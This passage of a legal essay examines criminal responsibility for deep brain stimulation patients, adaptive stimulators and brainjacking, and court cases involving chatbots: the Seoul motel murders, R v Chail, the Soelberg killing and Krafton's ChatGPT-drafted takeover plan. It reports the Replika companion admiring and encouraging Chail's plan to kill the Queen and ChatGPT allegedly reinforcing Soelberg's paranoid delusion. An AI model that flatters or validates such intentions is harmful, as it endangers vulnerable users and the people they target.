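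Courts have had little opportunity to apply this reasoning to stimulators. Klaming and Koops discuss eight cases in which Dutch courts used findings from neuroscience to assess responsibility, but in 2012 they knew of no published case of a DBS patient who had become criminal because of the treatment. In the tumour case, the judge offered treatment or jail before anyone knew about the tumour, and so did not weigh its effects.

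### Does it matter where a desire came from?

A patient might keep his self-control but act on a desire that seems foreign to him. Philosophers disagree about whether its origin should count.

On a structural view, responsibility depends only on how a person's mind is organised when he acts. In Harry Frankfurt's version, it depends on whether he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. A gambler who wishes he did not want to gamble is less responsible than one who is happy with the habit, whatever caused their desire to gamble. On a historicist view, how a person acquired the desire also matters.

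Sharp and Wasserman (2016) defend a historicist position in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility*. As Zawadzki explains their test, we imagine the patient reflecting critically, and for long enough, on how he came by the desire that led to his act. He deserves less blame if learning that it came directly from the procedure would make him feel alienated from the desire. He need not actually have reflected in this way.

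The case of a patient known as Mr B shows how the test can go against the defendant. While receiving DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, he became devoted to Johnny Cash's later songs and bought all of Cash's records. When the stimulator was off, he lost the interest and the self-confidence that came with it. He thought the stimulation had improved him, so he would probably have kept his new taste however long he reflected on it. If he had stolen one of the records, Sharp and Wasserman's test would do little for his defence, even though the stimulation had caused his desire for it.

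De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, looks at how the change came about. He thinks the right historical account must also consider the agent's control over her mental life and the fact that the intervention bypassed it. An advertisement can also give someone a desire, but he can consider that desire and reject it, whereas an electric current gives him no reason to accept or reject. This makes De Marco's approach more promising for someone like Mr B, whose enthusiasm for the change may itself be an effect of the current.

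A structuralist can reply that nobody chooses the genes or upbringing that shape his first desires. If an unchosen origin were enough to excuse people, very few would be to blame for anything. Bypassing is a narrower ground for excusing someone, but DBS patients differ from the victims in philosophers' usual examples, in which a manipulator implants a whole set of values and deletes the competing ones. A DBS patient has usually agreed to the operation and keeps most of his old values. The Dutch patient presumably still thought fraud was wrong in general.

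Criminal law is closer to the structural view when it decides guilt. A court asks what the defendant intended and whether he was able to obey the law, but not usually where his motives came from. Their origin may still affect his sentence, especially if turning down the stimulator's current would remove the danger of another offence.

Zawadzki would stop using these theories to decide who deserves punishment, because he thinks nobody deserves it in the required sense. He would use a patient's abilities to decide what to do next, which might mean treating him or confining him to protect others, much as public health authorities quarantine people with infectious diseases. This fits the psychiatric ward in the Dutch case quite well. Its value to a victim is less clear when the clinic has already adjusted the stimulator and the offender is no longer dangerous. Zawadzki would see no ground for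 punishing the offender, which many people would find hard to accept if he had kept substantial control of his actions.

### How often DBS changes people

A patient could also say that nobody warned him. This is not a complete excuse, because someone surprised by a new urge may still be able to resist it. But if he did lose control, the lack of a warning makes it hard to blame him for letting it happen.

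The *Model Penal Code* makes a similar distinction for intoxication. Under the Code, someone who takes a drug on medical advice has not intoxicated himself, so he may have a defence if the drug leaves him without substantial capacity to control his behaviour. The rule covers only substances, but the same reasoning applies to electrical stimulation.

What a patient can expect depends partly on how common these changes are, and the evidence on that is poor. Some interview studies suggest that many patients notice a difference. In Schüpbach's study of 29 people with Parkinson's disease, 66 per cent said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after DBS. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed 17 patients, and 8 reported changes in how they saw themselves. But feeling unfamiliar to oneself is much milder than the Dutch patient's mania, and samples this small cannot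 give a reliable rate.

Gilbert later criticised his own field for exaggerating the effects of DBS on personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that these supposed effects had become "an unchallenged narrative" among ethicists. A reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, reports that 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after DBS, and that the reviewers thought only 8 of those 21 provided significant evidence. These figures count papers, so they do not mean that a third of patients change.

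Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that ethical claims should match the evidence but doubted that the trials Gilbert and his colleagues wanted would reveal whether DBS directly causes the changes, because a patient who can suddenly walk again may become more assertive for that reason alone. In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen answered that unfounded warnings do harm too, because frightened patients may delay or refuse a treatment that would help them.

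Later work has not firmly established how often personality changes after deep brain stimulation. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) examines studies that used questionnaires, interviews or both, and identifies the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness. A 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation: Psychological and Neuroethical Perspectives*, notes that scholars still do not agree on what personality is.

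Figures from one illness may not apply to another. In Parkinson's disease, a change of personality is usually an unwanted side effect. Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder targets circuits involved in thought, emotion and reward, and *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change of personality may be part of recovery.

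de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients with that disorder and asked whether they had changed as people, since someone can feel less anxious or more confident without feeling like a different person. The researchers warn against sorting changes simply into good and bad. A patient may dislike a change and still say that it shows who he really is. They also point out that mania can make a patient's own verdict unreliable. A court should therefore be careful with a defendant who says "that wasn't me", and equally careful with one who insists that it was.

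For an individual defendant, the general rate matters less than what his doctors told him and what had already happened to him. One patient in Gilbert's interviews knew that the clinic had turned up the stimulator's current that day. "I knew what it was so I knew it was fixable," the patient said. Someone who understands the cause that well can no longer claim to be surprised by the change.

### Leaving the device on

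A patient may be open to a charge of prior fault once he knows how the stimulation affects his behaviour. Suppose a man hits his wife soon after the clinic increases his stimulation. The clinic turns it down and he becomes calm again, but he finds it hard to walk. He asks for the higher setting again without telling anyone about the violence, and a week later he breaks a stranger's arm. Even if he could not control himself at that moment, he was in control when he asked for the change, just as a driver who knows he has seizures is in control when he starts the car.

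The prosecutor would still have to show that he took an unjustifiable risk. Being able to walk is a very good reason to accept some danger, so the stronger criticism is that he hid the violence and took no precautions. He could have told the clinic and asked his wife to stay with her sister until they knew how he would react. A patient with a gambling problem could hand over his bank cards. The Dutch patient went much further and agreed to live in a psychiatric ward, so it would be hard to call him reckless if he later injured a nurse.

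Prior fault also has to match the offence. A man who foresees that he may become violent and ignores the risk can be guilty of recklessly injuring someone. But ignoring that risk does not mean he intended to defraud his neighbour, so it would not supply the mens rea for the forged contract. It would be different if he turned up the current to give himself the nerve for a fraud he had already planned. Then he would resemble Otto writing a false entry in his own notebook and waiting to forget that he had made it up.

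Patients often have limited control over their stimulation. Leentjens and colleagues point out that someone taking pills can stop at once, while a DBS patient largely depends on a doctor to change the settings. His fault may then be that he doesn't call the clinic. If he is already manic, he may not see any reason to call, and the prosecutor would have to find an earlier time when he was lucid and understood the danger. A doctor who knew about the violence and restored the higher setting without follow-up might share the blame.

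### When an algorithm sets the current

In ordinary DBS, a doctor chooses the settings and the device delivers the same pulses continuously until someone changes the settings. A closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulator also records brain activity and uses it to adjust the current. The neurologist Martijn Beudel, quoted in Skipr's *Nieuwe techniek ingezet bij parkinson verschijnselen*, explains that the electrodes constantly measure signals that indicate whether symptoms are present and how severe they are.

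These devices have begun to move from research into ordinary treatment. In January 2025, Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, gave adaptive stimulation to a patient outside a study, according to SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease the following month. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, expect future devices to use machine learning that adapts as it analyses the patient's brain data.

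Suppose a neurologist lets an algorithm vary the current in a patient's brain stimulator between two limits. One evening the algorithm raises the current almost to the upper limit, and the patient becomes agitated and punches a man at a bus stop. Neither the patient nor the neurologist chose that setting at that moment.

The patient's own excuse still depends on whether he could control himself, even if an algorithm rather than a doctor set the current. But prior fault is harder to prove with an adaptive stimulator. With a fixed setting, he and his family would have had days or weeks to connect his temper with his last appointment. An adaptive stimulator might make him aggressive for ten minutes and leave him calm before anyone thinks of calling the clinic.

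The cause is also harder to establish. Switching the device off and on would not necessarily recreate what happened at the bus stop, so an expert would need a record of the current at nine o'clock. Even a record of a sharp rise could mislead, because the device reacts to brain activity. The patient might already have been angry, and his anger might have altered the signal that raised the current. The exact order of events would therefore matter. A record showing that the current was low all evening would badly damage his defence.

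The neurologist chose the limits, and may be negligent if she never checked how the patient behaved near the upper one. If the algorithm misread the signal, the manufacturer may be at fault. A system that keeps learning after it leaves the clinic may do things that neither the neurologist nor the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a device has caused a wrong and no person meets the conditions for blame.

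Some philosophers would fill the gap by treating the device as a moral agent. Tesink and colleagues describe an influential account by Floridi and Sanders, on which a system qualifies if it is autonomous, interacts with its surroundings, adapts and does things with moral consequences, even if it has no mental states. Critics set a higher standard, often requiring consciousness. Tesink and colleagues mainly ask whether a stimulator could violate its user's right to mental integrity. They conclude that it could only if it were a moral agent and remained sufficiently distinct from the user, because people generally hold such rights against others, not themselves. They leave blame for later work.

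Calling the stimulator an agent would not help a criminal court much, since nobody can prosecute it. The court can also acquit the patient without finding another culprit. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel may kill someone without anyone being guilty of a crime, and an unforeseeable change in the stimulator's current could have the same result. The man at the bus stop might still have a civil claim against the manufacturer or the clinic.

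In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) use "brainjacking" to mean unauthorised control of another person's brain implant. They think people will soon be able to interfere with the software settings of DBS systems. If an attacker raised the current to make the patient violent, and the patient lost control and assaulted someone, the patient could be an innocent agent and the attacker could be guilty of the assault.

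Designers can also give the patient more control over the device. In *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues distinguish devices that act without the user's involvement from those that keep him "in the decisional loop" by giving him feedback and some control. Such a device might warn a patient when it detects the start of an aggressive episode and let him decide whether to accept stimulation. He would have a chance to prevent the violence, but would find it harder to claim that he had no warning. If he dismissed the alert, walked into a crowded bar and attacked someone, the record of his refusal could become the main evidence against him.

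## A murder trial in Seoul and knowledge gained from a chatbot

On 27 August 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced Kim So-young, aged 20, to life imprisonment for murdering two men with drugged drinks. She said she had only meant to put them to sleep. The court found that she had known they might die, and much of its evidence came from her questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and the answers she received.

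### The drinks and the questions

Kim had a prescription for benzodiazepines, sedatives that can stop a person's breathing in an overdose. Prosecutors said she got them by pretending to have post-traumatic stress disorder. According to the indictment, she crushed the pills with the handle of a kitchen knife and mixed the powder into a hangover remedy (The Asia Business Daily, *Because of Theft Complaint... 'Motel Serial Murder' Kim Soyoung Feigned Psychiatric Treatment*). Prosecutors accused her of drugging six men between October 2025 and February 2026.

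In mid-December a man she was dating drank one of these mixtures in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, and lost consciousness. Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026) describes the ChatGPT conversations in the judgment. Shortly after the man reached hospital, Kim asked whether antidepressants and sleeping pills would show up in a drug test. After he woke up and said he would go to the police, she told ChatGPT she was anxious that they "might misunderstand" and think she had drugged him. He also messaged her, "I might never have woken up." The indictment alleges that after reading this message, she consulted ChatGPT about the dangers of sleeping pills.

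In January, before meeting another man, Kim asked ChatGPT whether a person could die from taking too many sleeping pills. It answered that "in the worst case, it could result in death". She also asked what sentence she might face for involuntary manslaughter, or for abandoning someone who then died. That day she left the man unconscious in a motel, and he died. *‘Could it kill someone?’* (Gioino, 2026) gives the date as 28 January and reports that Kim left alone about two hours after they arrived. A second man died after going to a motel with her on 9 February.

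Prosecutors said Kim doubled the dose after seeing an earlier victim fall into a coma, although she already knew from ChatGPT that an overdose could be fatal (The Asia Business Daily, *Prosecutors Indict Kim Soyoung in 'Gangbuk Drug Serial Murders'*, 2026).

### From injury to murder

Police first arrested Kim for inflicting bodily injury resulting in death. In South Korea, this offence covers someone who means to injure a person and causes a death they did not intend but could have foreseen. By 19 February, police had changed the charge to murder, partly because of the chat record. Financial News' *Woman in Her 20s Accused in Motel Serial Killings Repeatedly Asked ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police official who said Kim was "fully aware" that the drugs and alcohol could kill when taken together.

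Her lawyers replied that she was young, had no medical knowledge and wanted only to make the men lose consciousness. She said she had been trying to avoid unwanted sexual contact, which she feared because of an earlier assault. At the closing hearing she told the court that she did not specifically remember what she had asked ChatGPT.

The judges rejected her account of her motive. 서 (2026), in *김소영은 왜 남성들에게 약물을 먹였나…108쪽 판결문 보니*, reports from the 108-page judgment that the court found no sign of unwanted contact by four of the men, including the two who died. One of the dead men had turned down her first suggestion that they go to a motel, saying he would rather take time to talk. The court thought her main motive was greed, often for small sums. After another man passed out, she unlocked his phone with his fingerprint and sent herself 55,000 won.

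The court convicted her of murder on the basis of dolus eventualis, not direct intent, so prosecutors had to prove that she both foresaw the risk of death and accepted it. A former judge quoted in Financial News' *Kim So-young faces first-instance sentencing today in Gangbuk Motel killings case* (2026) said this is very difficult to prove because it depends on the defendant's inner state. Seo's *Kim So-young, convicted in the 'Gangbuk motel murder' case, sentenced to life* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that she "gradually became aware" of the risk through her searches, and that she "could have fully foreseen" the deaths. Showing that she could have foreseen the deaths would not be enough to establish intent, because a careless person could have foreseen them too. The finding of intent depends on her actual awareness of the risk, together with evidence that she accepted it, such as the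 larger dose and her decision to leave an unconscious man alone.

The grade of intent also affected the sentence. Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty, which South Korea retains but has not carried out since 1997. The court chose life imprisonment, taking into account her lack of direct intent, her low intelligence, and her father's abuse of her as a child. It acquitted her of injuring one of the six men because evidence was lacking.

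Kim appealed the next day and the prosecutors soon afterwards, so the findings about her intent are not final. At the first appeal hearing, in October 2026, her side again denied the charges, and the judges planned to finish hearing arguments in December, according to Edaily's *'강북모텔 연쇄살인' 김소영 2심 첫 재판…12월 변론 종결* (2026).

### What the chat record proves

A question about a lethal dose proves little on its own. Kim had her own prescription for sleeping pills, and someone with such a prescription might ask out of curiosity or fear whether too many could kill her. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gioino that Kim's questions were factual and would not have raised an alarm the way a statement about self-harm would.

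Whatever her reason for asking, she knew that an overdose could cause death once she had read the chatbot's answer. Giving a man the same kind of drug later that day is therefore strong evidence that she foresaw that he might die. Her follow-up questions strengthen that evidence, because a log normally records only that an answer appeared on a screen, but a user who goes on to ask about sentences for manslaughter has probably read the answer.

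Those follow-up questions also fit the court's choice between the two forms of intent. A person can commit involuntary manslaughter or abandonment without wanting anyone to die. Someone who asks about these crimes is thinking about a death she might be blamed for, but is not necessarily planning to cause one.

The timing of Kim's questions also affects what they can prove. Financial News reports that she asked about a fatal overdose before she met the man, but gives no exact time for her questions about punishment. If she asked those before he drank, they help to show what she foresaw when she gave him the drug. If she asked them while he lay unconscious, they are better evidence about her decision to leave without calling an ambulance. That decision could itself make her liable, since many legal systems require anyone who endangers another person to try to save them.

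The record is much weaker evidence about the earlier drinks, because a warning in January cannot show what Kim knew in December. Police said that she had asked about lethal combinations even before her crimes. But the court accepted that she might not have known of the risk of death at first and had learned of it later, from ChatGPT and other platforms, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026).

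Other evidence supported the finding about her knowledge. By January she had seen a man fall into a coma and had read his message about it. Prosecutors also relied on her having drugged her last victim while under investigation, but reports differ on what was being investigated. One says it was the first death, whereas Financial News' *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case* (2026) quotes the prosecutors as referring to an investigation for aggravated assault. Kim would have learned from a death investigation, but not from an assault investigation, that her drink might have killed someone. She said she first learned of the two men's deaths when police arrested her.

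People also aren't always candid with a chatbot. Kim's anxious messages in December, in which she appeared to deny drugging the man, may have been an attempt to create a record of innocence. She seems to have done something similar on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. In leaked messages, she told one victim she was disappointed he had fallen asleep first. The Asia Business Daily's *Disappointed You Fell Asleep First* reports that investigators suspected he was already unconscious and that she was preparing an alibi.

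Korean lawyers who spoke to The Asia Business Daily raised further problems. Lee Seongyeop, a professor at Korea University, said AI conversations can serve as indirect evidence but have limited value as direct proof of the facts of a crime. For example, a chat log could not show what was in the men's drinks. Kang Mingoo, a lawyer, compared such a log to a suspect's earlier statement, to which the hearsay rule may apply. Investigators may also be unable to recover deleted conversations. If a warning survives but a later reassurance is lost, the log will make the user look guiltier than she was.

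The same article describes a US case with a weaker link between the chat and the crime. Prosecutors accused a rideshare driver of starting a deadly wildfire in Los Angeles and noted that he had earlier asked ChatGPT for images of a burning city. They said the images gave some insight into his state of mind months before the fire. Kim asked about the danger that killed two men, whereas a person can want a picture of a burning city without any thought of setting one on fire, and the picture would teach him nothing about what a fire could do.

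### The same killings under the Model Penal Code

The Code has no grade called dolus eventualis, so a US court applying it would have to classify Kim's state of mind differently. On the Seoul court's findings, she did not kill purposely, because the men's deaths were not her aim. She probably did not kill knowingly either, because ChatGPT had described death as the worst case, not as a practical certainty. The men she drugged before the first killing had all survived. The larger dose made death more likely, but it would be hard to prove that she thought it practically certain.

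Kim fits the definition of recklessness much better, because she knew of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it. Under the Code, a reckless killing is murder instead of manslaughter if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Prosecutors would argue that Kim showed such indifference by giving a stronger dose after a coma and then walking out. The Code also presumes this indifference when a killing happens during certain serious crimes, including robbery, so proof that she drugged a man to take his money could help them too.

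Kim could therefore be guilty of murder in both systems, but on different grounds. In Seoul the prosecutors had to prove that she accepted the possibility of death. A US jury would have to decide whether her recklessness was bad enough to be treated as murder, like an intentional killing. If not, she would be guilty of manslaughter.

### If ChatGPT had called the drink safe

Suppose ChatGPT had wrongly answered that even a large dose of the pills, taken with alcohol, causes nothing worse than a long sleep. Kim believes this and gives a man the drink, and he dies. Her belief is a mistake of fact, and its legal effect depends on the grade of fault.

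If she sincerely thought the drink was harmless, she did not give it to the man to kill him and did not know that it would. If she wanted him dead and gave him the drink hoping that ChatGPT was wrong, she would still have acted purposely.

Whether she was reckless depends on whether she still had any worry after reading the chatbot's answer. The man in December had nearly died and had told her so. A prosecutor would ask why one reassuring answer outweighed what she had seen. The wording of her question would also matter. If she had left out the alcohol or given a smaller dose than she planned, the answer did not cover what she did, and the omission might suggest that she was avoiding the truth. But if the answer removed her worry, she did not consciously disregard a risk, even if trusting it was foolish.

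Kim could still be negligent. The leaflet in the packet probably carried a warning about alcohol, and any pharmacist could have given her one. Under the Code, carelessness depends partly on the purpose of the conduct. The carer who relied on a dosing app gave her father morphine to relieve his pain, which is a good reason. Kim had no acceptable reason to give these men sedatives, so a jury could easily find a gross departure from reasonable care.

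The carer would have done nothing wrong if the app's figure had been right, whereas Kim would have drugged a man without his consent even if ChatGPT's reassurance had been true. Under the Code, a mistake does not fully excuse someone who would have been committing another offence if the facts had been as she believed, but it lowers her liability to that offence. For Kim, that would be at least assault. In South Korea, the false reassurance might have returned the case to the charge on which police first arrested her. English law would probably treat Kim's conduct as manslaughter, because a person who causes a death by committing an obviously dangerous crime can be guilty of it even without foreseeing that anyone would die.

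The reassurance would help the defence, but a careful offender could manufacture it. She might ask the same question in several ways until she got the answer she wanted, then keep only that conversation. The court would need the whole record to tell whether she had been misled.

### R v Chail and a chatbot's encouragement

Kim obtained information from a chatbot, whereas Jaswant Singh Chail received encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and described his plan. The replies were admiring, and one assured him that he could do it.

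Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making a threat to kill and possessing an offensive weapon, so no jury had to decide whether he was insane. His mental state was still central when Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him in October 2023. The judge accepted that Chail had lost touch with reality and become psychotic, but found that he had begun to have homicidal thoughts, and to act on them, before the psychosis. He also found that Chail had intended to kill the Queen, not merely to alarm her.

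Hilliard referred to psychiatric evidence that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, was vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. His vulnerability helped explain his behaviour, but the plan was still his own. The same would have been true if a human girlfriend had urged him on, though she could also have been charged.

Chail's sentence reflected both his illness and his guilt. Hilliard imposed nine years in custody and five more on extended licence, and ordered him to stay in a psychiatric hospital until he was well enough to move to prison. An ordinary hospital order would have provided treatment without a prison term.

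In Kim's case, the chat record helped prove that she knew of a danger she denied having foreseen. Chail told both the chatbot and the police what he meant to do, so his messages were more useful for tracing how his plan and his illness had developed together.

### When a chatbot feeds a delusion

A false belief that someone picks up from a chatbot may be a mistake of fact, but it is not a mental illness. To plead insanity, a defendant needs a disease or defect of the mind.

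The traditional English test for insanity comes from M'Naghten's Case (1843). The defendant must have had a disease of the mind that left him unaware of what he was doing, or unaware that it was wrong. The judges also thought that if a man is sane apart from a single delusion, the law should treat him as if the delusion were true. If he kills someone he imagines is about to kill him, he has an excuse, because self-defence would justify the killing. If he kills someone in revenge for imagined damage to his reputation, he is guilty, because revenge would be no defence even if the damage were real.

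This distinction makes the content of a chatbot's replies important. A man with psychosis might believe that his neighbour is pumping poison gas into his flat, and a chatbot's replies might confirm this and describe her as an immediate danger to his life. If he attacked her believing he had minutes to live, the M'Naghten judges might have excused him. He would have a weaker case if the conversation had persuaded him that she deserved to suffer for what he thought she had already done.

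The *Model Penal Code*'s insanity test is broader, since it also covers loss of control. Neither test depends on whether the illness came from a chatbot, a bereavement or his genes. His earlier choices might matter if a doctor had warned him that these conversations were making him dangerous and he had continued them while still well enough to understand.

A person who fails the insanity test may still have a partial defence to murder. In England, diminished responsibility reduces murder to manslaughter if a recognised medical condition substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself. The condition must also help to explain the killing but need not be its only cause, so a chatbot's encouragement could be another cause without defeating the defence. The Code has a similar rule for a killer under extreme mental or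 emotional disturbance. The disturbance must have a reasonable explanation, judged from his situation and the circumstances as he believed them to be.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. His mother's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Because he died, no criminal court had to decide whether he was insane.

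If such a defendant survived, his chat history could help either side. Months of messages might let a psychiatrist date the start of the delusion more reliably than an interview after the arrest would. The messages might also include questions like Kim's about drug tests and prison sentences. A man who asks how long he would go to prison for killing his neighbour will struggle to persuade a jury that he did not know the killing was a crime.

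## Krafton's takeover plan and intent formed with a chatbot

Kim So-young's questions to ChatGPT helped to show what she foresaw. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, decided five months earlier, ChatGPT had helped to write the plan itself. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought a studio, and its chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to deal with a payment he did not want to make. On 16 March 2026, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled that Krafton had broken its contract with the studio's sellers. Will sits on the Delaware Court of Chancery, an American court that hears business disputes without a jury.

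### The deal

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the maker of the underwater survival game Subnautica, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million over the studio's best four consecutive quarters, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full $250 million.

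A buyer on these terms can save money by delaying a game. The contract therefore left control of the studio, including launch dates, to founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and manager Ted Gill. They kept that control as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which meant serious wrongdoing such as a felony or an intentional act of dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio planned to release an early version of Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million if sales went very well, but its analysis put the studio's value at only about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase and thought Krafton had overpaid. He told a colleague that it felt awful "to be taken advantage of" and worried about being a "pushover".

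### From a complaint to a plan

Kim began to consider firing the three men. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed them for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

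At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what Krafton should do if there was no deal. It produced a five-point strategy, which Kim passed to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Krafton followed most of the chatbot's recommendations over the next month, Will found.

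| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Get in first with the public, and keep repeating that quality and fans' trust matter most | Posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites on 12 June, falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Shut the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online shop for its games, so that it could not release Subnautica 2 |
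| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a formal letter on 10 June demanding that they return to their old jobs, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |
| Offer key staff packages to stay, and line up replacements | Appointed a part-time chief executive after the dismissals; some key staff left |
| Combine hard and soft tactics so that moderates in the studio push for a compromise | Negotiated with Gill over a buyout while keeping control of Steam, and considered replacing the founders but not him |

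The judge matched only the first three recommendations to particular acts. The other two match less closely, since a company in this position might well have negotiated and found a new manager anyway. Even a close match does not prove that an idea came from the chatbot. For example, Yoon circulated a draft message to fans on 4 June, at about the time Kim obtained the strategy.

The five points do not mention dismissing anyone. When the talks stalled on 27 June, Yoon wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Four days later Krafton sent all three men termination letters.

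At trial, Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation he began after Park's warning. ChatGPT's answer about cancelling the earnout survives because he repeated it to Park. He told her that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. That wording hints that he had asked before and received more encouraging replies, but nobody can check this without the log.

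### Pretext, remedy and settlement

In the termination letters, Krafton gave only one reason, that the three men intended to release the game too early. In court it dropped that reason and said instead that the founders had secretly given up making games and that all three men had downloaded huge amounts of company data.

Will rejected both grounds for the dismissals. Krafton had known for months that Cleveland was working on films and McGuire on social projects, and the two men had openly cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The downloads were wrong, but the men made them to protect the studio's work from a takeover and returned the files when Krafton asked. Neither the change in roles nor the downloads were an intentional act of dishonesty, which Will read as requiring a "conscious objective to deceive". That standard closely resembles purpose in the Model Penal Code, but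 she applied it to the men Krafton had dismissed, and whether Krafton broke the contract did not depend on what Kim intended.

Kim's motives mattered because Krafton had discovered the downloads after the dismissals and could rely on them only if it proved that it would really have fired the men over them. The judge did not believe its witnesses. She concluded that Krafton, faced with a nine-figure bill, "went searching for a pretext". In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger say that the chats revealed the company's strategic intent and that the court relied on them to establish pretext. They probably overstate how important the chats were to that finding. In that part of the opinion, Will's main evidence is the exchange between Kim and Park, and ChatGPT appears only in the footnotes.

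She ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and restore his access to Steam, and barred it from using the studio's board to block the launch. She did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract had promised. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of time Krafton had kept Gill out. A second phase of the case was to decide whether Krafton owed damages.

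On 20 March the studio's side accused Krafton of leaking a release date to the press to limit Gill's choices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026). The early version of Subnautica 2 came out in May and sold more than four million copies. On 1 July Krafton announced that the parties had agreed to end the suit but did not disclose the terms, 문 (2026) reports in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*. Gill stepped down again. Reports differ on how much the developers will receive. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports much larger bonuses for them, while 楊 (2026), in *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕*, says that the studio's staff will receive the full $250 million.

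The settlement left one question about Kim's intent unanswered: whether Krafton acted with the "primary business purpose" of depriving the sellers of their earnout, which the contract also forbade. The sellers would have had to prove that purpose in the second phase, and the deleted chats might have mattered much more there.

### Whose intent did the plan express?

On one view, the user supplies the end and the aid supplies only the means. The order of events in the Krafton case supports this. Kim resented the earnout and was thinking about dismissals before he consulted ChatGPT, and he carried on after both Park and the chatbot gave him discouraging answers. He also knew what he wanted from particular steps. He told colleagues that the message to fans should win public support and "legal validation of our legitimacy", and suggested that ChatGPT draft it. On this view, Kim made the plan his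 own, as a manager does when he orders a plan from a consultant, reads it and has his staff carry it out.

On the rival view, an aid can turn a grievance into a firm intention. Many executives complain about bad deals but never lock a studio out. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes wanting something from intending it, because an intention commits a person to a plan and to working out the steps. At the end of May Kim had a complaint and a few options. Soon afterwards he had a named task force, a list of measures and an "implementation roadmap". His colleagues raised doubts as well as helping him. Park told him that the game was not in such bad shape, and another Krafton employee suspected that people were inventing excuses not to pay. A chatbot that drafts the next step on request can make it easier to go on without answering such doubts.

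It is hard to say how far this happened to Kim. Bratman also thinks people can intend an end before working out how to achieve it, so Kim may already have made up his mind and lacked only a method. It is also unclear who first proposed taking over the studio. 楊 reports that ChatGPT suggested either renegotiating or taking over, whereas the opinion credits ChatGPT only with the idea of the task force.

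The division between ends and means also fits this case less neatly than it seems to. Wanting to pay less did not breach the contract, and Kim was free to ask the sellers for a better deal. But the means, seizing control of the studio and dismissing its leaders without cause, did breach it. If ChatGPT supplied the idea of locking down Steam, it supplied part of the wrong. Kim still chose it, though, and a person acts purposely towards the steps he deliberately takes, whoever thought of them, as well as towards the result he hopes for. Kim had the written strategy in front of him, unlike someone who gives a machine a vague goal and never looks at how the machine pursues it.

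On the second view, a person could be less to blame if the aid took advantage of a weakness. Jaswant Singh Chail was lonely and becoming psychotic when a chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Kim, by contrast, ran a large company, had a legal department and received a clear warning the day he turned to ChatGPT. If the chatbot made him more determined, that may be a reason to criticise its design, but it barely excuses him.

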